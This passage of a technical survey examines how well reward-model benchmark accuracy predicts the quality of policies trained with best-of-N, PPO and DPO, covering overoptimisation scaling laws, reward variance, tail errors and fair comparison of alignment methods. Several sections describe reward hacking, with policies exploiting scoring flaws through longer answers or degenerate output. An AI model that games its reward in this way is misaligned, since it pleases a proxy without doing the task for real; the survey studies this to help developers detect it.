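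Label accuracy missed the one reward model that ruins a policy, a failure too serious to dismiss as an outlier. But this is one case, and label accuracy predicts the other results moderately well. The fidelity score still needs testing on judges that other people built, because Lai and colleagues trained two of the seven judges specifically to give explanations that match the references. The score also doesn't apply to ordinary reward models, which give no explanations.

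*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. In each pair, one answer meets the user's personal requirements and the other avoids them. The team optimised Qwen2.5 0.5B with six reward models, and a larger Qwen model judged the resulting answers against the same requirements. The Spearman correlation between accuracy on these pairs and the policy's results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier sets of personalised pairs, it was between 0.03 and 0.14.

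Ma and colleagues' results don't support their claim that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With only six reward models, about a quarter of all random orderings would give a correlation at least as high as the 0.37 they found. They defend the rankings by pointing out that each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs, but this reduces only item-sampling error, not the uncertainty from having so few reward models. The least accurate model, InternLM2-1.8B, averaged 54% and still produced the second-best results with both best-of-N and PPO. The PPO runs also had no drift penalty, and two of the six policies ended up worse than the starting policy.

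### Why the studies disagree

Here are the main results side by side.

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Final measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | Another reward model | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.71 on hard prompts (Pearson) |
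| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Malik and colleagues | 9 good, same family | PPO | Nine tests | −0.33 (Spearman) |
| *ToolRM* | 11 | Best-of-32 | Five tool-calling tests | 0.84 (Pearson) |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Eight tests | 0.22 to 0.38 (Pearson) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Judge with user's requirements | 0.26 (Spearman) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Judge with user's requirements | 0.37 (Spearman) |

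The strongest correlations come from best-of-N studies with many or very different reward models, and the weakest come from studies with small groups of reward models, mostly using PPO. Some of the apparent difference between best-of-N and PPO is therefore due to the number and range of reward models. But Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues each used the same reward models for both methods and still found a lower correlation with PPO, so the choice of reward models doesn't explain the whole difference.

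Accuracy can predict reinforcement learning results when the benchmark suits the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 varied reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO. Accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, a correlation of at least 0.77. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10%. Both comparisons used the same reward models and policies, so the range of reward models and the choice of algorithm cannot explain the difference.

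A suitable benchmark can still miss weaknesses that appear only during optimisation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that RewardBench scores generally track reward model quality, but that a higher score does not necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy gained reward mainly by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Shang and colleagues tried to make accuracy a better predictor by weighting each wrongly ordered pair by how much harm it would do in training. Their weighted versions usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

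For best-of-N, a developer can reasonably start with the reward model that scores highest on relevant prompts. For PPO, a low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a lead of 5 or 10 points between two decent ones is weak evidence of which will produce the better policy. A better approach is to keep several candidates, preferably built on the same model as the policy, and compare them in short PPO runs.

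## Why reward models with equal accuracy produce different policies

Accuracy gives every test pair the same weight. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning depend much more on the highest-scoring answers than on the rest, and reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Reward models with equal accuracy can therefore produce different policies for several reasons, and a developer can check for most of them before starting a full training run.

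### Rare flaws with very high scores

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain some flaw, such as an invented citation, and the reward model scores those answers above all others. A random pair contains exactly one flawed answer with probability $2\times0.01\times0.99$, or 1.98%. The flaw can only change the order of those pairs, so it lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. Best-of-N returns a flawed answer whenever at least one of the N samples has the flaw, which happens with probability

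$$1-(1-0.01)^N.$$

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a serious flaw, and a reward model scores those answers above all others. About 2% of random test pairs will match a flawed answer with a sound one, so the error lowers test accuracy by about 2 points. Best-of-n sampling, however, will select a flawed answer whenever at least one of the n samples contains the flaw. The chance of this is 15% for best-of-16, 47% for best-of-64 and 92% for best-of-256. Another reward model could lose the same 2 points by misordering answers of nearly equal quality, and users would hardly notice.

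For PPO, the outcome depends on how far the flawed answers score above the rest. If all other answers share one score, flawed answers make up half of the ideal policy's output once their lead reaches $\beta\ln 99$, or about $4.6\beta$. This formula describes the end of training. Rare errors matter much less early on, because a policy-gradient update weights each answer by its current probability. Shang and colleagues prove that if a reward model is wrong only on sufficiently improbable answers, training with it stays close to training with the true reward. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy, and it requires the errors to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts.

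*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) simulates this kind of flaw by raising the scores of a few rare, low-quality answers. As N, the number of answers sampled, increased, the average score of the selected answers kept rising, but their true value peaked and then fell when the scores were wrong enough. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a real case in robotics, where an aggregate metric hid a visual reward model's poor performance on the cases that optimisation made more common.

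The easiest way to find such a flaw is to plot a best-of-N curve. The developer selects answers at several values of N and has a judge other than the reward model evaluate them. With 200 prompts and N = 64, about 95 of the selected answers would have the flaw. A test of 1,000 random pairs would include only about 20 affected pairs, and if the model's accuracy is 80%, these would be hard to spot among about 200 ordinary errors.

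### Measurements of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes as optimisation continues. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of them. Write $k$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in true quality followed

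$$k(\alpha-\beta k)\ \text{for best-of-N},\qquad k(\alpha-\beta\log k)\ \text{for PPO},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model (this $\beta$ is not the drift penalty). The first curve peaks at $k=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and then declines. Gao and his co-authors proposed it after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Their reward models probably made similar kinds of mistakes, because they shared an architecture and a single source of cleanly labelled pairs. That may be why this result seems to conflict with the wide differences in later studies.

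Later work extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, trained Qwen3 reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and used the trained models to select from up to 8,192 answers. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40% from 600 comparisons to 300,000.

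Aouad and colleagues' data clearly rule out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons or its square root, but are less decisive about the exact form. For the smallest reward models with noiseless labels, the square root of the logarithm explains 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm explains 99.0%. They also found each peak using the true reward. A developer can't see the true reward, and has to estimate the peak from a best-of-N curve with independent judgements.

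### What independent noise would do

The simplest model of an imperfect reward model adds random noise to true quality. Let the qualities of a policy's answers to a prompt be normally distributed with variance $\sigma_q^2$, and let the score be quality plus independent normal noise with variance $\sigma_z^2$. The share of score variance that comes from quality is

$$d=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_z^2}.$$

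For two random answers, the difference in quality has variance $2\sigma_q^2$, the difference in score has variance $2(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_z^2)$, and the covariance of these differences is $2\sigma_q^2$. The differences therefore have correlation $\sqrt d$.

The reward model is right when the two differences have the same sign. To find how often that happens, rescale both to variance 1 and write the quality difference as $U$ and the score difference as $\sqrt d\,U+\sqrt{1-d}\,V$, where $U$ and $V$ are independent standard normal variables. The point $(U,V)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Each difference is positive on one side of a line through the origin, and the angle between the two lines is $\arccos\sqrt d$. The signs disagree in two opposite wedges of that angle, which together take up $\arccos(\sqrt d)/\pi$ of the circle. So

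$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\arccos\sqrt d}{\pi}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt d}{\pi},\qquad d=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12)\big).$$

In this model, an answer that scores one point above average is, on average, only $d$ points above average in true quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers improves expected quality over the average by $\sqrt d$ times as much as choosing the one with the highest true quality.

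| Accuracy (%) | $d$, share of a score gain that is real | $\sqrt d$, share of the possible best-of-N gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Wen and colleagues start from the same assumptions and derive an integral for accuracy. They describe it as too complex to solve analytically and plot it numerically instead. The arcsine formula is the exact solution of that integral, so it gives the same curve.

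If real reward models followed this curve, equal accuracy would mean equal best-of-N results, and more optimisation would never reduce quality. When Wen and colleagues plotted their ten reward models, some were far from the curve. With the cleanest reward model as the standard, true quality hardly fell as N grew, but with a standard trained with 15% of its labels flipped, quality fell noticeably for nearly all the other models, including pairs with similar accuracy. Gao and colleagues point out that a fall of this kind rules out independent normal noise as the only source of error. Real errors depend on the answer: a reward model that favours confident answers overrates all of them, and errors are much larger on some kinds of answer than on others.

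The formula also applies only to random pairs of the policy's own answers, labelled by true quality. The answers in benchmark pairs often differ more in quality. With $d=0.5$, a reward model correctly orders 75% of random pairs, but 92% of pairs in which the better answer is two standard deviations better. Putting 92% into the formula would give a $d$ of 0.94, almost twice the true value.

The formula can be applied to on-policy accuracy to give a baseline for the gain expected from best-of-n selection. The best of 16 answers by true quality is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. By the formula, selecting with a reward model that has 75% on-policy accuracy should gain about 1.25 standard deviations. If independent ratings of the selected answers show a gain of only 0.6, the reward model's errors are probably concentrated among the answers it scores highest.

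### When incorrect answers have the wider spread

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the scores of correct and incorrect answers as two separate distributions. Suppose that both are normal, that correct answers score $g$ points higher on average, and that the standard deviations are $s_c$ for correct answers and $s_w$ for incorrect ones. Accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer is then

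$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{s_c^2+s_w^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Swapping the two standard deviations leaves accuracy unchanged but can reverse the effect of a large N. Here are two invented reward models, both with a mean score of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. Model A has standard deviations of 1.5 for correct answers and 1 for incorrect ones, and model B has the reverse. Both have an accuracy of 71%, and half of the policy's answers are correct.

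| N | Correct answers selected by A (%) | Correct answers selected by B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 73 | 65 |
| 64 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,024 | Over 99.9 | 21 |

With model B, the very highest scores mostly belong to incorrect answers, because their scores vary more. Best-of-N helps at first, then loses everything it gained by N = 64. The paper estimates the turning point as

$$N^\star=e^{\,g^2/\left(2(s_w-s_c)^2\right)},$$

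which is about 7 for model B. This is an approximation based on extreme values, and the actual peak is a little earlier.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) applies a similar analysis to reinforcement learning and concludes that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among high-scoring answers. A reward model with such errors can look acceptable while the policy is near its starting point, but the win rate collapses as the policy moves away. This agrees with the earlier finding that accuracy on good and very good answers is the better predictor for PPO.

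When an answer key exists, a developer can check for this by plotting the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately. Otherwise, the developer can measure accuracy on pairs drawn from the highest-scoring tenth of the policy's answers. Even a well-behaved reward model will be less accurate on these pairs than on random ones, because their scores are closer together, so this measure is best used to compare candidate reward models with each other.

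### Too little spread in the scores

The mechanisms so far lead the policy towards bad answers, but a policy can also learn very slowly from a reward model that ranks every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the spread of scores over a policy's answers to one prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random answers.

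A simple case shows why it matters. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, or logit, for each answer $y$, and write $V$ for its average score. The gradient of $V$ with respect to that logit is $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)$. Since $\pi(y)^2\le\pi(y)$, the squared length of the whole gradient satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-V)^2\;\le\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)^2=\text{reward variance}.$$

If the scores are almost equal, the gradient is almost zero and the policy barely moves. For real language models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

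$$\big(\text{average reward variance under the starting policy}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. The hard part of the proof is showing that a small gradient cannot quickly become large during training. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a very small learning rate, and its constants depend on the network, the length of the answers and the drift penalty.

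Two more theorems use the simpler policy with one logit per answer. One shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, yet fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong, as long as the inaccurate model scores some very good answer much higher than everything else. The other shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. If a reward model separates only answers that a policy almost never writes, that policy learns almost nothing from it, though another policy might learn quickly. These results don't apply to best-of-N, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

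Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, using one reward model's scores as the ground truth for quality. They trained five other reward models on data with different shares of on-policy pairs. They made a sixth by compressing the ground-truth scores without changing their order, and put all the scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
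|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

After one pass of reinforcement learning over the prompts, the gain in true quality had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The perfectly accurate model with compressed scores did significantly worse than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward, whose variance was 0.256. With longer training, the learned reward models stopped improving true quality sooner than the true reward did, and true quality sometimes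 fell.

These correlations rest on only six reward models, and the 95% interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. The artificial sixth model has a large effect on the accuracy figures. Among the five trained reward models, on-policy accuracy and reward variance give the same ranking, so on-policy accuracy would have been just as good a guide. Accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers gives nearly the reverse ranking. For ordinary reward models, this experiment therefore supports testing on the policy's own answers at least as strongly as it supports measuring variance.

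A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model that produced the largest true gain depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which has the lowest RewardBench score of the four, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but not true quality, because it was too inaccurate. Variance affects how fast the policy changes, but faster change doesn't help if it is in the wrong direction.

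A developer can measure within-prompt spread without labels by sampling perhaps 16 answers per prompt and calculating the standard deviation of their scores. To compare reward models on a common scale, the developer divides each model's spread by the standard deviation of its margins on a shared set of pairs.

### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen Qwen3 models to judge whether an answer to a science question meets each criterion in a list. They combined the weighted results into a reward for the answer. They then used each judge to train a separate copy of the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o scored the resulting policies. Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers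 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The last column shows the average standard deviation of the reward among four answers to one prompt, late in training, for the three judges the team examined.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Score of the trained policy | Spread within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head on 0.6B model | 0.793 | 0.562 | – |
| Head on 1.7B model | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.032 |
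| Head on 4B model | 0.851 | 0.588 | – |
| Head on 8B model | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.0005 |
| 8B model that writes its verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.102 |

The reward head on the largest model agreed most with GPT-4o on fixed answers but trained the worst policy. It gave every answer in every sampled group a reward above 0.95, so GRPO had almost no signal for distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The judge that wrote out its verdicts had by far the lowest agreement with GPT-4o, but its rewards had the widest spread, and it trained the second-best policy.

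Xie and colleagues call the lack of spread in the 8B head's scores a possible explanation for the poor policy, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Each policy comes from a single seed, and the spread was measured on eight groups of four answers per judge. It was also measured after 800 training steps, when the policy may already have learned to write answers that the 8B head scores near the maximum. The lack of spread would then be a result of overoptimisation instead of the cause of the poor policy. One of that policy's answers supports this reading, since it repeated the text that marks the start of an assistant's reply and GPT-4o gave it a zero. Measuring the spread at the start of training and at several checkpoints would help to separate the two explanations.

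### Wrong scores that speed up learning

Some reward-model errors lower accuracy but improve training. Shang and colleagues show this with a policy that can give an excellent answer with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, or bad ones with −1. If the mediocre answer is much more common at the start, policy-gradient training first moves nearly all probability to it. The policy then stays there for a long time because almost all its answers get the same reward, so the gradient vanishes. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 prevents this, and the policy moves straight to the excellent one.

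The same thing can happen with partial credit. The team trained Qwen3 1.7B to satisfy two constraints in the same answer; one constraint might be to start with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, giving half the reward for each could teach the policy only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach both, although partial credit worked better in some other cases.

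Harm-aware accuracy, a proposed measurement, doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's current average, because such answers rarely gain probability. Computing it requires only some extra samples from the policy. But in tests of 13 reward models on each of four policies, its correlation with the results of reinforcement learning never reached 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it can't replace a short training run.

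### Worst cases

How bad can a policy be if the reward model's errors are small on average? Regret is the true quality lost by optimising the reward model instead of true quality itself. For best-of-N there is a simple limit. An answer can be selected only if it is among the N samples, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as before. If the scores differ from true quality by $e$ on average over the policy's answers, they differ by at most $Ne$ on average over the selected ones. Counting this once for the answers that the reward model selects, and once for those that true quality would have selected, gives

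$$\text{regret}\le 2Ne.$$

If quality is scored from 0 to 1 and the average error is 0.001, regret is at most 0.13 for best-of-64. At N = 1,000 the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale. A small average error therefore guarantees low regret only if the amount of optimisation is small enough. Fluri and colleagues study this problem for learned reward functions in general, and *CriticHack* cites them for the conclusion that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret.

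Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, they prove that this holds across all stochastic policies only if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any imperfect reward model can therefore be hacked in principle, so a developer can't use the theorem to choose between two of them.

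A KL penalty, which discourages a policy from drifting away from its starting model, does not always prevent it from scoring highly with almost no gain in true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, some policies can reach arbitrarily high scores this way despite the penalty. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the optimal policy does improve true quality.

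The KL penalty can fail to stop a policy from exploiting rare scoring errors. Suppose one answer in a trillion has a score that is too high by a million. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by 1,000. The KL divergence is about $0.001\times\ln 10^9$ minus 0.001, or 0.02, so the penalty is negligible. The other 999 answers in every thousand are the same quality as before. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends penalising the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each answer's probability. That divergence would be about a million in this example.

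Real reward models give bounded scores, so the infinite rewards in the theorem cannot occur. But no sample of practical size would contain an answer that appears once in a trillion responses, so neither pair accuracy nor a best-of-N curve would reveal it.

### Running the checks on one set of answers

A developer can make most of these measurements from a single sample of the policy's answers.

1. Take 200 prompts like those planned for training, sample 64 answers to each from the policy, and score all 12,800 with every candidate reward model.
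2. Calculate the spread of scores within each prompt, and count the prompts on which nearly all the answers get the same score.
3. Draw two random answers per prompt and have a trusted judge pick the better one. At 75% accuracy, 200 pairs give a standard error of about 3 points, so a close comparison needs more.
4. Select the best of the first 1, 4, 16 and 64 answers to each prompt and have the judge rate them without seeing the scores. This takes at most 800 ratings per reward model.
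5. Run reinforcement learning briefly with the remaining candidates, then repeat the second step on new answers and read the ones with the highest scores.

If a program can check every answer, the fourth step can use the whole sample. When a prompt's $M$ answers are sorted from lowest to highest score, best-of-N on a random subset of $N$ answers selects the one in position $j$ with probability $\binom{j-1}{N-1}/\binom{M}{N}$. Weighting each answer's quality by this probability gives a much less noisy curve than a single draw. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind, as did Aouad and colleagues.

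The fifth step matters most for PPO. A flaw that appears in one answer in 100,000 will probably be missing from a sample of 12,800, but PPO can make it common. It may then be obvious to anyone who reads the new answers.

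## Comparing training methods and reporting the comparison

Researchers often introduce a new loss function or alignment method and argue that it is better because it reaches higher test accuracy than the standard one. Ordinary choices about data and settings can change accuracy by more than most new losses do, so the claim depends on whether the researchers made those choices as carefully for the standard method as for their own.

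### What must be equal

A fair comparison gives both methods the same:

- **Backbone.** Both methods start from the same checkpoint, since two models of the same size can differ a great deal.
- **Pairs.** If the new method filters or adds training data, the researcher also trains the standard method on the changed data.
- **Tuning effort.** Each method gets the same number of trial settings, over ranges that suit it.
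- **Number of runs.** Each method gets the same number of seeds.

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models while developing RewardBench 2, and their results show how much these choices matter. The nine models below share a backbone (Tulu 3 8B SFT), a set of about 270,000 pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the data).

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
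|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

The RewardBench 2 scores span 13.7 points. A researcher who tuned a new loss carefully but ran the standard one once, at the highest learning rate for one epoch, could report a gain of 8 points even if the two losses were identical. Training both methods for the same number of epochs doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a second epoch raises scores at the two lower learning rates and lowers them at the highest. Some of the variation is noise, since two pairs of models in the team's PPO experiments have identical listed settings but scores that differ by 0.9 and 1.0 points.

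The next table gives the best score for three backbones and three sets of training pairs.

| Backbone | Tulu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

With both sets of pairs, the choice of backbone changes the score by up to 5 points. Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu pairs raises the score by 3.4 points with Llama but 9.6 with Qwen, so a gain measured on one backbone may be much larger or smaller on another. The averages also hide trade-offs. On the Tulu backbone, using the Skywork pairs instead of the Tulu pairs raises the Focus score by 22 points and lowers the Factuality score by 11.

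For each figure in this table, the team took the best of several runs, judged by score on RewardBench 2 itself. The number of runs also varied, with most of the early tuning done on Tulu 3 8B SFT. The extra runs made a high score more likely for that backbone, but it still came last with the combined pairs, so the advantage of the other two is probably real. Gaps of half a point, such as the one between reward models built on the SFT and DPO versions of Tulu (68.2 and 68.7), mean very little.

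### Twenty versions of DPO

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of DPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 of them, using the same code, data and starting model (Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct) and five seeds each. The test was GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, so the results measure how well the policy answers problems, not its accuracy on preference pairs.

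Models trained with DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. The best variant, ORPO, solved 53.9%. The difference has a p-value of 0.013, which would count as significant in a single comparison. With 19 comparisons, some may look significant by chance, so Li lowered the threshold to 0.0026. At that threshold, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

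Li's experiment is too small to support the conclusion that changing the loss yields negligible gains. With five seeds, a variant with the same spread as DPO would need a true advantage of nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold. An advantage of 4 points, like ORPO's, could easily be real and still fail. The results do support the weaker conclusion that a few runs are far too little evidence for a published gain of 1 or 2 points from a new DPO variant.

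The study also shows that methods can share the same settings without being equally well tuned. All the methods used the same learning rate, and those with a $\beta$ set it to 0.1. But SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length before multiplying by $\beta$. On a 100-token answer, a $\beta$ of 0.1 therefore has the weight that 0.001 would have in DPO. SimPO's poor result may be due more to this setting than to the method.

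SimPO was also the worst of the five main offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, so a ranking from a small model may not hold for a large one. The results at 7 billion are less certain because the training code ignored the seed, which made supposedly separate runs identical. Li found and fixed the fault and reran experiments at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but the table still gives a spread of 0.0 for three methods at 7 billion. Unless the problem is convex, a spread of exactly zero usually means that the seed isn't reaching the training code.

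Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, analysed 33 preference-optimisation methods and found that many have the same objective written in different forms. If two methods share an objective and one performs better, the cause must be the settings, the path that training took, or chance.

Deciding how much tuning is enough is harder. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks. On tasks with continuous actions, the ranking of algorithms still depended on the tuning budget after the best scores had begun to level off. The paper suggests trying 25 to 50 settings per algorithm as a compromise. Most groups can't afford to try that many for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, but they can still try the same number for both methods and report it.

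### The implicit reward

Many papers on DPO and its variants report a reward accuracy, even though these methods produce no separate reward model. The reward comes from the formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Write $q^*(x,y)$ for an answer's probability under the ideal policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Solving the formula for the reward then gives

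$$r(x,y)=\beta\log q^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. DPO puts the policy $\pi$ that it is training in place of $\pi^*$ and inserts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, it drops out of the margin. The implicit reward is what remains:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log q(x,y),$$

where $q(x,y)$ is the answer's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under the reference policy.

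The accuracy of a DPO policy's implicit reward is the share of pairs in which training raised the chosen answer's probability by a larger factor, or lowered it by a smaller one, than the rejected answer's. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a DPO policy is already the ideal policy for its own implicit reward. There is therefore no later optimisation step whose outcome this accuracy might help to predict, and a researcher can evaluate the policy's answers directly.

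The implicit reward can rank a pair correctly while the policy is still more likely to write the rejected answer. Suppose the reference policy writes the chosen answer with probability 0.01 and the rejected one with probability 0.04, and training raises these to 0.015 and 0.045. The probabilities have grown by factors of 1.5 and 1.125, so with $\beta=0.1$ the implicit rewards are 0.041 and 0.012. The pair counts as correct, although the policy is still three times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one.

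| Reference: chosen, rejected | After training: chosen, rejected | Implicit reward correct? | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.04 | 0.015, 0.045 | Yes | Rejected |
| 0.01, 0.04 | 0.005, 0.010 | Yes | Rejected |
| 0.01, 0.04 | 0.050, 0.040 | Yes | Chosen |
| 0.04, 0.01 | 0.045, 0.015 | No | Chosen |

In the second row, both answers have become less likely, and the policy has moved probability to answers outside the pair, which may be worse than either. The last row is the reverse of the worked example. The right answer is three times as likely as the wrong one under the policy, but the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly because the ratio used to be four to one.

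Papers also compute this accuracy in different ways. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes another variant of DPO, normalises each answer's reward by its length before comparing the two, which can change which answer scores higher if their lengths differ. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a convention of setting every answer's reference probability to 1 when the reference model is unavailable. The score then depends only on the policy's probability, and the pair in the worked example changes from correct to wrong.

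### Rankings by probability

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) examined how often a policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which they called ranking accuracy. They considered it more useful in practice than the accuracy of the implicit reward, because people sample answers from the policy. Well-known models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets.

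Perfect optimisation would do far better. Chen and colleagues show that if a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen answer, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the worked example, the reference ratio is 1 to 4. If 60% of raters prefer the chosen answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the second factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the ideal policy would favour the chosen answer by about 14 to 1. On a dataset with several raters per pair, the ideal version of Zephyr would typically have ranked 99% of pairs correctly, compared with 42% for the real model.

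Training stops long before it reaches that ideal. When the team trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, the loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. A pair's loss can fall a long way before its ranking is corrected, because the loss required depends on how strongly the reference model prefers the wrong answer. To reverse the 4-to-1 preference in the example, DPO has to lower the pair's loss from 0.69 to 0.63. Long answers can differ in log-probability by 50 or more, and reversing a gap of that size requires a loss below 0.007.

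The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. A policy that still gives the rejected answer a higher probability may have learned the preference, and its implicit reward may show that. Length also lowers ranking accuracy, because longer answers have lower probabilities and the chosen answer is usually longer. Correcting for length raised Zephyr's ranking accuracy from 42% to 54%. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and their last experiment shows why. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a baseline. Once the policy had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

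### Implicit rewards and linear heads on the same model

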